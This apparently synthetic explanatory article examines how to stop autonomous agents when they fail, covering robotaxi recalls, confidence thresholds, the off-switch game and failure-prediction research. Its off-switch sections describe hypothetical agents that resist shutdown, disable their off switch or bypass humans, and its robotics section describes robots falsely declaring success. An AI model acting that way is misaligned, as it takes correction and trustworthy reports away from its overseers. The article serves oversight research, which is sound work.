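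Koopman argues that after a collision a car should wait briefly for remote staff, and should not move until it has located everyone nearby, including anyone underneath it. Stationary cars block traffic, and Koopman suggests that the heavy criticism Cruise had already faced for stranded cars may have influenced the design. Even so, a short wait is a minor problem compared with the harm in this case. A rule to stop whenever the situation is unclear would not suit every machine, however, since Schiaparelli crashed because it stopped its thrusters.

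Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless vehicles. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that the fault could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 to 100 million miles. The report also said that, on 2 October, a car with the updated software would have stayed where it was. Cruise installed the update in its supervised test cars, but it had already paused its driverless fleet. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, closed its investigation in January 2025, citing the recall and the end of Cruise's operations (*ODI Resume*, 2025).

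A similar fault led to another recall in 2025. On 8 May, an e-scooter rider ran into a stationary Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) explains that a stopped or very slow-moving car could lose track of a person lying right next to it and drive off.

Zoox's software lost track of the person, whereas Cruise's had misclassified the collision, but both cars moved because of a wrong estimate of what was around them. Zoox paused its driverless cars and, by 21 May, had updated the software in every affected vehicle on public roads. The recall covered 270 vehicles. The company says the fault did not create the same risk at higher speeds, partly because a separate system detects impacts and alerts remote staff. But an alert doesn't by itself keep a car in place, and Cruise's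 remote staff connected only after their car was already moving.

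## Can a model's confidence decide when to stop it?

The simplest way to use an agent's confidence to stop it is to halt the run or hand it to a person when confidence falls below a threshold. A more ambitious design has the agent itself calculate whether to go ahead or ask someone first. Both designs work only if confidence falls while intervening can still help.

### What a threshold catches

In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 runs fail, and an overseer is considering stopping any run in which the model's confidence falls below 80%. To test this threshold, the overseer lets every run finish and records when confidence first fell below it.

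| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Failure, alarm before the point of no return | 8 |
| Failure, alarm after the point of no return | 22 |
| Failure, no alarm | 20 |
| Success, alarm | 95 |
| Success, no alarm | 855 |

Of the 125 alarms, 30 (24%) are for runs that fail. Stopping at every alarm would halt only 8 of the 50 failures (16%) in time, and would also stop 95 good runs. The 22 late alarms still have some value, because halting a run that can no longer succeed saves computing time and can limit the damage. In the Gemini CLI case, an alarm after the first overwritten file would have saved the others.

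The agent in this example could be perfectly calibrated. Suppose its confidence averages 76% at the moment of an alarm and 97.7% at the end of the runs with no alarm. Both averages are correct, since 95 of the 125 flagged runs succeed and 855 of the other 875 do. An overseer who checked these numbers would find no error, yet 42 of the 50 failures would pass their point of no return without an alarm.

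The timing of a drop in confidence matters far more to the overseer than to the average score. Suppose each run lasts 40 steps, and confidence in the 22 late cases had fallen from 90% to 70% ten steps sooner, early enough for the overseer to act. The share of failures stopped in time would rise from 16% to 60%. But only 220 of the 40,000 estimates would change, and the Brier score averaged over all of them would improve by less than 0.002.

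An alarm's reliability also depends on how often the agent fails. This threshold flags 60% of failures and 10% of successes. If those rates held on harder tasks where half of 1,000 runs fail, the threshold would produce 300 true alarms and 50 false ones, so 86% of alarms would be correct. The alarms would not come any earlier, though, and the share of failures stopped in time could still be 16%.

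Longer tasks produce more false alarms because each check is another chance for the estimate to dip briefly below the threshold. If each check of a healthy run had an independent 0.26% chance of falling below it, 40 checks would flag 10% of healthy runs and 400 checks would flag 65%. Successive estimates are usually related, so the real increase should be smaller. An overseer can reduce false alarms by waiting for several low readings in a row, but waiting for three delays the alarm by at least two steps.

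### Moving the threshold

A higher threshold catches more failures, and sooner, but it also stops more good runs. The table continues the invented example. Its last column shows how many more good runs the overseer loses for each additional failure stopped in time, compared with the row above (or with no threshold, in the first row).

| Threshold | Failures flagged | Flagged in time | Successes flagged | Alarms that are failures | Good runs lost per extra timely stop |
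|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 15 | 2 | 19 | 44% | 10 |
| 80% | 30 | 8 | 95 | 24% | 13 |
| 90% | 42 | 20 | 354 | 11% | 22 |
| 94% | 48 | 30 | 692 | 6% | 34 |

The best threshold depends on how much harm a failure does. If one failure does as much harm as losing 20 good runs, the best threshold in the table is 80%. If it does as much harm as losing 50, the best is 94%, despite its 692 false alarms. If it does only as much harm as losing five, no threshold in the table is worth using. These comparisons ignore any benefit from late alarms and assume that an alarm ends the run. If a person instead checks each flagged run and lets the good ones continue, a false alarm wastes only the time spent checking, and a much higher threshold becomes practical.

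Recalibration can't improve this trade-off, because the threshold moves with the relabelled scale and the same runs trigger alarms at the same steps.

Estimating the numbers in such a table takes many runs. If 8 of 50 failures set off a timely alarm, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 29%. The overseer also has to know when each failed run passed its point of no return. Finding that point for 50 failures would take about 16,500 restarts at the rate Shen and colleagues needed for coding runs.

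### Low values in runs that are going well

A critic's value estimate can fall because the agent has succeeded and little reward is left to collect. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* gives an example from Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it unlocks each of 22 achievements, such as making a stone pickaxe. Each point of health gained or lost changes the reward by 0.1. In one run, the agent had nearly every achievement except the diamond by step 300, and its value estimate was close to zero. The estimate stayed low until the agent found a diamond at step 610.

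A threshold on this value would have stopped the agent when it had almost finished the game. To test whether the critic used the agent's inventory to estimate progress, the researchers swapped the inventories of an early and a late scene in each of 10,000 episodes. The late inventory lowered the value of both scenes in 89.1% of episodes.

An overseer can correct for this by adding the reward collected so far to the current value. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that an agent has collected 12 points and its value is 6, for a total of 18. If it completes another achievement, it has 13 points and a value of 5, so the total is still 18. If it makes a fatal mistake and the critic's value drops to 0, the total falls to 12. The total therefore falls when the agent loses expected reward, but not when it collects it. This works only if the critic's value drops after the mistake.

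Low values in Crafter did accompany one real problem, which was that the agent ended 69.0% of the 10,000 episodes by walking into lava. Lava kills without any negative reward, whereas a slow death from hunger or thirst subtracts 0.1 for every point of health lost. Once little reward is left to collect, a quick death can therefore give a higher total than staying alive. Just before the agent entered the lava, its value was negative in 72% of cases, and its food, water or energy was almost always very low. Another agent, trained with a penalty of 2 for dying, did not do this and completed the two hardest achievements more often.

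A threshold at zero would have raised an alarm before many of those deaths. But the value estimate stayed near zero for most of the later game, so the same threshold would probably have stopped many runs that were in no immediate danger. The penalty worked better because the problem was in the reward.

### How an agent's choices lead to overrated states

As the earlier discussion of Q-learning showed, choosing the highest of several noisy estimates favours those that are too high. An agent that chooses this way therefore tends to reach states whose values it overestimates, and a stop threshold is least likely to trigger there.

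Suppose an agent faces 1,000 positions, each with one move that leads to a dead end. Its critic correctly gives 950 of these moves a low value, so the agent avoids them. The critic wrongly rates the other 50 as the best moves available, so the agent makes them.

The critic recognises 95% of the 1,000 dead ends, but none of the 50 that the agent enters. If the overseer's threshold uses the same critic, no alarm is raised at the moment of the mistake in any of those 50 runs.

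Real agents can enter dead ends that their critics recognise if they act partly at random, if the environment produces an unlucky result, or if every available move looks bad. A critic may also recognise a dead end only at a later position, so the alarm comes late. Even so, an overseer who tests a critic on randomly chosen positions will tend to overrate it. A fairer test uses positions that the agent reaches through its own choices.

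The same effect occurs without dead ends. Suppose an agent picks the plan with the highest estimate from ten plans that each have a 50% chance of success, and each estimate is equally likely to be 30% or 70%. The estimates are right on average, but at least one of the ten is 70% in 1,023 cases out of 1,024. The agent therefore nearly always acts on an estimate of 70%, and a rule that stops it when the estimate is below 60% would almost never apply.

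A language model's stated confidence usually doesn't determine its next action, so this selection should affect the confidence less. But the same network produces both the plan and the confidence, so an oversight that makes a bad plan look good can also raise the stated chance that the plan will work.

### Retries and human review

Confidence is still worth collecting because it takes little extra computation. A critic's value estimate is often already available, and a model can state its confidence in a short extra answer. Confidence is also often better than chance at separating successes from failures, particularly at the end of a task. It is best used where a late or false alarm does little harm.

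One such use is choosing which finished work a person should check first. In the invented batch, the 125 flagged runs contain 30 failures, while 125 runs picked at random would contain about six. A reviewer with time for 125 runs would find almost five times as many failures by checking the flagged ones. This needs neither good calibration nor a carefully chosen threshold, because only the order matters. Late alarms are as useful as early ones here, provided the reviewer looks before anyone relies on the work and the run itself did no lasting damage. The 20 failures without an alarm would remain among the 875 unchecked runs.

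An overseer can also use an agent's confidence to decide when it should try again. Suppose an agent answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 right. Its final confidence is low for 280 of the wrong answers and 120 of the right ones. The overseer discards these 400 answers, and the agent retries those questions from scratch. If 60% of the new attempts succeed, the agent ends up with 480 + 240 = 720 right answers. If the overseer had discarded 400 answers at random, the expected total would have stayed at 600.

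The gain may be smaller in practice because the flagged questions are likely to be harder. Since 30% of the discarded answers were right, retrying helps only if more than 30% of the fresh attempts succeed. At exactly 30%, the total is 480 + 120 = 600, the same as without retrying. Li and colleagues' web-research agents did improve by retrying, but a second attempt can't undo actions such as deleting a file.

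### An agent that decides whether to ask

An agent could also use its uncertainty to decide when to involve a person. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed this with a game between a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action whose benefit to the human is U, which is negative if the action does harm. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot has three options:

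- It can act at once, bypassing the human. On average this is worth E[U].
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either allows it or switches the robot off.

A human who always chooses well allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is then worth max(U, 0) in each case, or E[max(U, 0)] on average. Without asking, the best the robot can do is the larger of E[U] and 0. The gain from deferring is the difference:

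Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This gain is never negative, because max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as both E[U] and 0. If the robot would otherwise act, Δ equals E[max(−U, 0)], the average harm that the human would prevent. Δ is above zero whenever the robot gives some probability to both a harmful result and a beneficial one.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates the game with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an assistant may book an expensive hotel. The assistant considers every benefit between −40 and 60 equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks, there is a 60% chance of approval, and approved bookings are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the range is instead −10 to 90, booking without asking is worth 40 and asking is worth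 40.5. The assistant should still ask, but the gain from asking has shrunk from 8 to 0.5.

The gain shrinks much faster when the belief follows a normal distribution. With a positive mean μ and a standard deviation σ, it is

Δ = σφ(μ/σ) − μΦ(−μ/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. The table gives the result for a mean of 1.

| Standard deviation | Robot's probability that the action is harmful | Gain from asking |
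|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.396 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.004 |
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.000002 |
| 0.1 | practically zero | below 10⁻²⁴ |

In the basic game, asking has no penalty, so the robot should ask even if the expected gain is tiny. In practice, a question takes someone's time. If that time is worth 0.01, or 1% of the action's average benefit, the robot should ask when the standard deviation of its estimate is 1 but not when it is 0.5. At the threshold, about 0.58, the robot still estimates a 4% chance that the action is harmful.

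The robot calculates this gain from its own belief, which may be wrong. Suppose the evidence justifies a standard deviation of 1, but the robot uses 0.5. It calculates a gain of 0.004, which is too small to justify asking, so it acts at once. The real gain would have been 0.083. Similarly, an agent whose value estimate stays high after a failure would benefit from help, but it calculates that it would gain almost nothing by asking.

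An ordinary critic is even worse for this purpose because it outputs a single number with no measure of uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent which can't learn more about its reward can replace its uncertainty with an average without changing its behaviour. But the human's decision gives the agent new information, and an agent that has kept only the average can't calculate the value of that information.

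Making an agent as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, robots with more uncertainty than the evidence justified had a stronger incentive to wait, but they produced less value for the human. The loss was larger when the robot had many possible actions, because it still had to pick a good one to propose. The robots were most useful when their uncertainty matched the evidence. This calibration requirement is strict, because the robot needs an accurate probability of harm for the particular action it is considering.

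### When the human makes mistakes

The guarantee that asking never hurts depends on a human who always chooses well. To relax this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action with benefit U. In their main example, the human mostly makes mistakes when little is at stake. For a normal belief, the gain becomes

Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|Pr(C)

Here π′ is the slope of π, so it measures how strongly the human's decision responds to the benefit. C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the human's decisions carry information. The second term is what it would lose if the human overruled it at random. A robot that is already fairly certain (small σ) gains little from the human's information, so asking is worse than acting if the human is fairly unreliable. In the paper's example, a self-driving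 car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error. Five numbers are enough. Let p be the probability that the action is good, g its average benefit if it is good and h its average harm if it is bad. Let r₁ be the chance that the human correctly allows a good action and r₂ the chance that they correctly stop a bad one. Asking is then worth

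p·r₁·g − (1 − p)(1 − r₂)h

In the hotel example with the range −10 to 90, p is 0.9, g is 45 and h is 5. Asking is worth 40.5r₁ − 0.5(1 − r₂), and booking at once is worth 40. Asking is therefore as good as booking at once if the human approves every booking, and slightly worse if the human stops every bad booking but also rejects 1.3% of good ones. For a confident agent, the main risk in asking is that an overcautious person will reject a good action.

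Neth calculates that if the human is equally likely to err in either direction, the assistant does better by booking without asking once the human's error rate exceeds about 1.2%. In general, this threshold is the gain Δ divided by the average absolute value of U. For the normally distributed beliefs in the table, it is 22% at a standard deviation of 2, about 7% at 1, and 0.4% at 0.5.

These limits are much higher if the agent takes rare disasters into account. Suppose an action has a 99.99% chance of a benefit of 1 and a 0.01% chance of a loss of 1,000. The average is still positive, at 0.90, so the agent would act if it couldn't ask. But asking prevents an average loss of 0.1, and it remains worthwhile until the human errs in about 9% of cases. An agent can therefore be 99.99% sure of success and still be willing to ask. If its model leaves out the disaster, though, it calculates no gain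 from asking, and any human error is a reason to act alone.

An agent can also ask a human and then ignore the answer. In the hotel example, with an error rate of 2%, following the human's decision is worth slightly less than 40, while listening but remaining free to choose is worth exactly 40, because the assistant will make the booking regardless of what the human says. Neth concludes that an incentive to learn from people is different from an incentive to obey them. Even the incentive to learn isn't universal. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst possible outcomes may avoid free information because it could be misleading.

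*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that an agent may have an incentive to disable its off switch even when the human is fully rational, because the human can lack information that the agent has. Suppose an action looks harmful on average from what the human can see, but the agent has an extra measurement indicating that it is safe. The human would sensibly stop the action, so the agent expects a better result from going ahead. This helps if the measurement is right, but if it comes from a broken sensor, the agent bypasses the person who could have prevented the accident.

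### When the agent's model is wrong

In all these calculations, the agent's distribution over U includes the true value. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that an off switch is needed most when the distribution leaves out the true value. The off-switch game is based on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a framework in which an agent pursues a person's goals and has to infer them from what the person does.

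In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so it is worth either 2 or −50. Only the human knows θ. The agent is uncertain about θ and can learn about it from the human's instructions. But one agent in ten has a programming error that replaces the minus sign with a plus. In that agent's model, the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

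The faulty agent takes the risky action whatever the human recommends, since both values are higher than 1. If the human then tells it to shut down, it continues, because shutting down is worth 0. No instruction can help, because the instructions are evidence only about θ, and the action looks good for either value of θ. The agent is faulty and θ is 1 in 5% of cases, and the loss of 50 in those cases lowers the average result by 2.5. Even if all the other cases earned the maximum of 2, the average would be −0.6.

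Carey compares this with an agent that has a hard-coded rule to shut down when told to. The human first recommends the safe action, then orders the agent to stop if it takes the risky path anyway. A working agent then earns 1 and a faulty one 0, so the average is 0.9.

The sign error is an extreme case of the overrated dead ends discussed earlier. The agent has some uncertainty, but not about the thing it has wrong. If it can still succeed in every possibility it considers, an order to stop looks to it like a human mistake. A critic that mistakes a stuck box for a movable one can produce the same result.

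Any safeguard can fail if its builders make an error, and Carey accepts that some part of the system must work. But the off-switch result requires the agent's beliefs about everything relevant to be sound, while a hard-coded rule needs only a small module that its developers could check thoroughly.

The small module also has weaknesses. Carey shows that a faulty agent may take a route on which it can't receive the shutdown order. Giving the agent a large reward for shutting down doesn't solve this, because a working agent would then shut down too. Designers could instead give the agent the same reward it would have received by continuing, so that it has no reason to avoid the order. But then any small advantage of the route that blocks the order, such as a little extra computing power, is enough to make the agent take it.

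In an interview with Filan (2021), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the off-switch paper's first author, described a version of the game he had studied with Smitha Milli, in which a person recommends one of ten actions in each of many rounds. An agent that weighed each recommendation against its own estimate did better than one that always obeyed, as long as its model included everything the person cared about. Irrelevant features in the model did little harm, since the agent eventually ruled them out. But if relevant features were missing, the agent could be "confidently wrong" and might disobey even in the first round.

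Hadfield-Menell concluded that the right policy depends on how well the designers have identified what matters. He thought a self-driving car might reasonably weigh its own judgement against that of a passenger who has to work out quickly how to drive. When designers are less sure of their model, he favoured having the system generally obey people for a long initial period.

An agent could try to detect a bad model for itself. In a proposal by Milli and colleagues that Carey examines, the agent obeys for a fixed number of steps and then checks how well its model would have predicted the person's orders. It begins to use its own judgement if the predictions were good, and obeys permanently if they were poor. This would catch many errors, but Carey gives a case it misses, in which the agent's model treats two actions, one better and one worse, as the same action. The person keeps choosing the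 better one, so the agent's predictions appear perfect, but once the trial period ends, the agent performs the worse one every time.

### Learning until no doubt is left

Even an agent with a good model becomes harder to stop as it learns, because it gains less from asking the human as its uncertainty shrinks. It may also learn without giving up control. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that if the human's decision isn't the only source of information, the agent might disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere and then decide.

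Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers this a fundamental objection. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with an agent whose goal is to make paperclips in people's favourite colour. When people try to switch it off, it could let them, since they know the colour and it doesn't. But it would do better by its own standard if it resisted, found out the colour and then made the paperclips. The agent is uncertain only about the colour, while the mistake is in its goal of making paperclips.

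Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, disagreed. He argued that giving an agent a method for learning what people want is real progress, just as a method for calculating square roots is an advance on guessing them. He also maintained that the agent would eventually let itself be switched off, for the reasons given in the paper. Yudkowsky agreed that a correct learning method would be valuable, and probably much simpler than a full description of human preferences. But he thought the resulting agent would do the right thing without being open to correction, and that if the method were slightly wrong, the agent would do the wrong thing and still not be open to correction.

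Hadfield-Menell took a position between the two in his interview with Filan. He said an off switch is no longer necessary if the agent has set up its learning correctly and has truly removed its uncertainty, but that it is probably a mistake to build systems that become fully rational optimisers in the long run. When an agent declines to ask, an overseer can't tell from its confidence whether it has learned the right answer or its model ruled that answer out from the start.

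## Can an agent be trained to recognise that it has failed?

Ordinary training doesn't directly teach an agent to lower its estimate when a run goes wrong, so several research groups have trained a separate network to predict failure, or rewarded the agent for accurately stating its chances of success.

### Dead ends in intensive care

Fatemi and colleagues looked for dead ends in the hospital records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Nobody can experiment on these patients to find the best treatment, so the method only identifies treatments to avoid.

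It learns two value functions, both without discounting. The first uses the reward described earlier, −1 for death and 0 otherwise, so the value of a treatment is the negative of the lowest chance of death achievable with the best later care. The second uses a reward of 1 for recovery and 0 otherwise, so its value is the highest achievable chance of recovery. If a patient would still have a 30% chance of dying with the best later care, the two values are −0.3 and 0.7. The second function would be redundant if the values were exact, but the researchers use it to check the first. Both networks learn from the same records, however, and can share errors.

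The first value also limits how often a policy may choose a treatment:

π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

Here π(s, a) is the probability of choosing treatment a in state s, and Q_D is the first value function. A treatment with an 80% risk of leading to a dead end or immediate death has a Q_D of −0.8 or lower, so the policy may choose it at most 20% of the time. A policy that chose it 20% of the time would still have a 16% chance of both choosing it and causing one of those outcomes. The rule completely forbids only treatments that make death certain.

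The records covered 19,611 patients, of whom 1,881 died, and included 44 measurements for each four-hour step. There were 25 possible treatments, each combining one of five levels of intravenous fluid with one of five levels of drugs that raise blood pressure. Because deaths were rare, the researchers took two of every 64 training examples from the final steps of patients who died.

A state received a red flag when the median values over the 25 treatments fell to −0.25 or below for death and 0.75 or below for recovery. The table shows results for patients whose data were not used to train the networks.

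| | Patients who died | Patients who survived |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment flagged 24 hours before the end of the record | just over 12% | 0.6% |
| State flagged as a dead end up to 48 hours before the end | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Red flag lasting more than eight hours | 32.6% | 0.5% |

Only 13.9% of the patients who died had a red flag throughout their last eight hours. False alarms matter more than their low percentages suggest, because the test group had 2,660 survivors and only 282 deaths. If every record went back 24 hours, the rates in the first row would give about 34 correct flags and 16 false ones.

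A red flag is also a much weaker condition than a dead end. In theory a dead end has a value of −1, whereas a value of −0.25 leaves a 75% chance of survival. Learned values tend to be too high, which justifies setting the threshold somewhat above −1, but a patient who recovers was never in a dead end. Of the 151 patients the researchers studied around their first red or yellow flag (yellow has looser thresholds), 77 survived. The flags are better read as warnings of high risk.

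The values typically began to fall four to eight hours before the first flag, just as doctors sharply increased fluids and drugs. The treatments may have done harm, or doctors may have been responding to patients who were already getting worse. The records are not enough to tell which. Fatemi and colleagues also did not test the method at another hospital.

### Warning earlier by looking at the worst outcomes

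Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, changed the method to estimate the range of outcomes after each treatment instead of only the average. They then used the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst tenth. They also added a penalty that lowers the estimates for treatments that are rare in the records. On newer records of 6,188 patients, the revised method raised its first flag ten hours earlier on average.

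Flags came earlier by a similar amount for patients who survived, so part of that gain is a greater readiness to raise an alarm. The AUROC is a better test because it compares the methods across all thresholds:

| Estimate used | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average outcome | 0.663 | 0.769 |
| Worst outcomes | 0.774 | 0.791 |

Either change alone achieves most of the improvement. In principle, averaging over only the worst outcomes should not improve the ranking of patients. If the only outcomes are death (−1) and survival (0), a patient with a 4% risk of death averages −0.4 over the worst tenth of outcomes, and every patient with a risk of 10% or more averages −1. A perfect estimate would therefore score patients with 10% and 60% risks the same. The higher AUROC probably comes from more accurate learning, while the focus on bad outcomes works like a more sensitive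 threshold.

### Forgotten catastrophes

An agent can also learn about a danger and then lose that knowledge by avoiding it. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, studied this in agents that use a neural network for Q-learning. These agents train on stored experience, and as their accidents become rarer, the accidents disappear from recent experience or become a negligible share of all stored experience. Training then no longer keeps the network's values for the dangerous states low, and the agent drifts back towards them. A large penalty for accidents doesn't prevent this, because the examples that carry the penalty disappear too.

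Their remedy, *intrinsic fear*, is a second network that predicts the probability F of a catastrophe within a set number of steps. The method keeps two permanent lists of steps. After each catastrophe, the steps just before it go on the danger list and the earlier ones go on the safe list. The network always trains on equal numbers of examples from the two lists. If an agent has had 500 accidents in 10 million steps, and the 20 steps before each one count as dangerous, then dangerous steps make up 0.1% of the agent's experience but 50% of the second network's training data.

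During Q-learning, the agent subtracts λF from each step's target, where F is the danger model's output and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in dangerous states, an accurate danger model lowers the best achievable average reward by at most λε. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 1%, the reduction is at most 0.005 per step.

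In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, an ordinary agent typically had 4,000 to 5,000 accidents. The most successful agents with a danger model had a few hundred. In the Atari game Seaquest, the danger model raised the score, but the agent lost lives about as often as without it.

The number of steps counted as dangerous was crucial. In unsuccessful Cart-Pole runs, the danger model gave a probability above one half for exactly the last five moves before an accident. These predictions were correct but came too late to save the pole. Lipton and colleagues lengthened the danger period to 20 steps so that the model would also respond to states the agent could still escape.

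Forgetting can also affect deployed agents. A developer is likely to freeze an agent when it performs well, which is after its longest stretch with few accidents. The frozen critic's estimates for failed states may therefore be worse than they were earlier in training.

### Labelling irreversible states and asking for help

A robot that practises without supervision can knock an object off the table and then go on collecting useless data for hours. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, trained simulated agents to recognise this and request a reset. Their method has three parts:

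1. At each reset, a supervisor labels some of the states since the last one as reversible or irreversible. Every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, so a binary search can find where the change happened. A run of 25,000 steps needs about 15 labels.
2. A classifier learns from these labels, and the agent asks for help when the estimated probability that its state is reversible falls below 0.5.
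3. The critic's target for any action that leads to an irreversible state is the value of receiving a reward below the environment's minimum forever.

The third part avoids the slow correction described earlier, because the target is a fixed number and doesn't depend on the critic's own estimate.

| Task | Resets | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a mug on a table | 80 | 1,021 |
| Inserting a peg | 124 | 2,083 |
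| Running at a set speed | about 750 | 8,748 |

In the first two tasks, that is roughly one reset per 25,000 steps, and the requests became less frequent as training went on. But in a maze with trenches, the classifier marked almost everything away from the route to the goal as irreversible, including places the agent could have left. This helped the agent by narrowing its search, but an overseer who used the classifier to detect failure would get many false alarms.

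An irreversible state is also different from a dead end. Xie and colleagues assume that the best policy never does anything irreversible. In Sokoban, pushing a box onto a target in a corner is irreversible, so their method would penalise it even when the level requires it.

Some methods try to avoid human labels by training a classifier to tell which of two successive observations came first. The idea is that irreversible changes, such as a glass breaking, look wrong when reversed. Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) point out in *REVERSAL-BENCH* that this fails once the object has come to rest. A cup lying out of reach looks the same from one moment to the next, and so does a cup resting safely on the table, so neither pair of observations has a detectable order.

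Shaik and Venkataraman instead label states by searching in a simulator for a way back to the starting conditions. A failed search doesn't prove that there is no way back, so some recoverable states may be labelled unrecoverable. In one of their tests, a simulated arm learned to move objects without resets. As they moved the goals closer to the table's edge, the share of test runs that ended with the object out of reach rose from 10% to 95%. They could predict accurately which states were recoverable, but intervening helped mainly when the agent could still avoid an unrecoverable state.

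### Scoring confidence against the final outcome

The October 2026 paper *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* trained a language model's stated confidence directly. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, played a text game of household tasks and stated its chance of eventual success at every step. It attempted each training task six times. At each step, its reward included the term

1 − (c − Y)²

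where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 if that attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. The average of this term is highest when c equals the true chance of success. If that chance is 20%, stating 20% earns 0.84 on average and stating 50% earns 0.75.

The study tried four versions of the reward. None of them noticeably changed how often the agent succeeded, but the confidence changed a lot:

| | Before training | After training |
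|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 48% | 8–16% |
| Calibration error | 0.42 | 0.05–0.12 |
| Brier score | 0.250 | 0.044–0.054 |
| AUROC over the first three steps, all tasks together | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| AUROC over the first three steps, within the same task | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |

Much of the improvement in calibration came from learning that success is rare. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, partly because failed attempts last longer. Forecasting 5.7% at every step would give a calibration error near zero and a Brier score of 0.054, as good as the worst of the four trained versions.

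The rise in the overall AUROC is progress, but it came from telling tasks apart. Training did not clearly improve the agent's ability to tell which attempts at the same task would succeed. That comparison is imprecise because at most 20 tasks had both successful and failed attempts.

The agent described earlier succeeds in 90 of 100 attempts at an easy task and 10 of 100 at a hard one, and always states the right average for each. An overseer who stops every attempt below 50% confidence halts 90 of the 100 failures and only 10 of the 100 successes, but could have made all of those decisions before the first move. The ten failures on the easy task continue without an alarm, whatever goes wrong. Restarting the hard task doesn't help, because the next attempt has the same 10% chance of success. This kind of confidence helps decide which tasks to give to a person or a stronger model, but deciding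 when to interrupt a run requires confidence that distinguishes failing attempts from successful ones at the same task.

One reason for the gap may be that all six attempts at a task often end the same way. Training on such a group moves the confidence for that task in one direction at every step and gives no example of how a good attempt differs from a bad one. In a second text game, within-task discrimination improved over the first three steps, but the gain disappeared over the full episode. The results also don't rule out that the early gain came from the model stating its confidence in the required format more often.

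Training a model's stated confidence can make another signal less reliable. In a separate experiment on recorded runs, the spread of the untrained model's word probabilities predicted success better than its stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.81 in a shopping task. After training, stated confidence reached 0.85 on that task, but the AUROC for the spread of word probabilities fell to 0.43. An overseer who still relied on that spread would have rated a failed run above a successful one slightly more often than the reverse.

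### A critic that reads the simulator

An estimator can tell success from failure within a task much better when it has access to the physical state. In *CaPtain*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to control simulated robot arms by writing short programs, with up to 60 requests to the model per episode. A separate *physics critic* estimated the probability of success from 36 features of the simulator's exact state, such as the positions of objects and whether the gripper held one. The robot had only camera images and text reports of what its commands had done.

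The critic's AUROC was 0.96 overall and 0.87 among attempts from the same starting position, with a calibration error of 0.008. These figures cover every stage of an episode, including late ones where the result may be obvious, so they aren't directly comparable with those for the language model's first three steps.

Fan and colleagues also used the critic to end a training episode when its estimate stayed below 2% for five requests in a row. This rule ended 24–26% of episodes early. They exempted 5% of episodes, chosen more or less at random, and the rule would not have stopped any of the successful ones among them. The rule also improved learning. At the same stage of training, the robot's success rate was 72.5% with the rule and 62.9% without it.

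This shows that a low threshold can be safe for successful runs, but not how soon it detects failures. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) describes a way to measure that for a failure predictor on another simulated robot. The researchers restarted the robot four times from each saved state around an alarm, and counted the alarm as useful only if it came before the point of no return. Testing the 51 failures took 3,509 restarts, about 69 each, which is far fewer than the 331 per run in the coding study. Using so few restarts makes the test less precise, because a robot with a 30% chance of success fails all four restarts 24% of the time. Requiring later states to fail too reduces this error, but the test may still place some points of no return too early and count timely alarms as late.

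The physics critic needs the exact state, which isn't available in the real world, so it helps only if training with it improves how the robot behaves on its own. On test episodes, false success fell from 7.1% before this stage of training to 2.1% after it. Failures also became rarer, but false success still halved as a share of failures, from 16% to 8%.

The rewards at the end of an episode encouraged accurate reports:

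| How the episode ended | Reward |
|---|---|
| Success, and the robot declared it | 1 |
| Success without a declaration | 0.25 |
| Failure, and the robot simply stopped | 0 |
| The robot ran out of requests or time | −0.1 |
| Failure, but the robot declared success | −0.3 |

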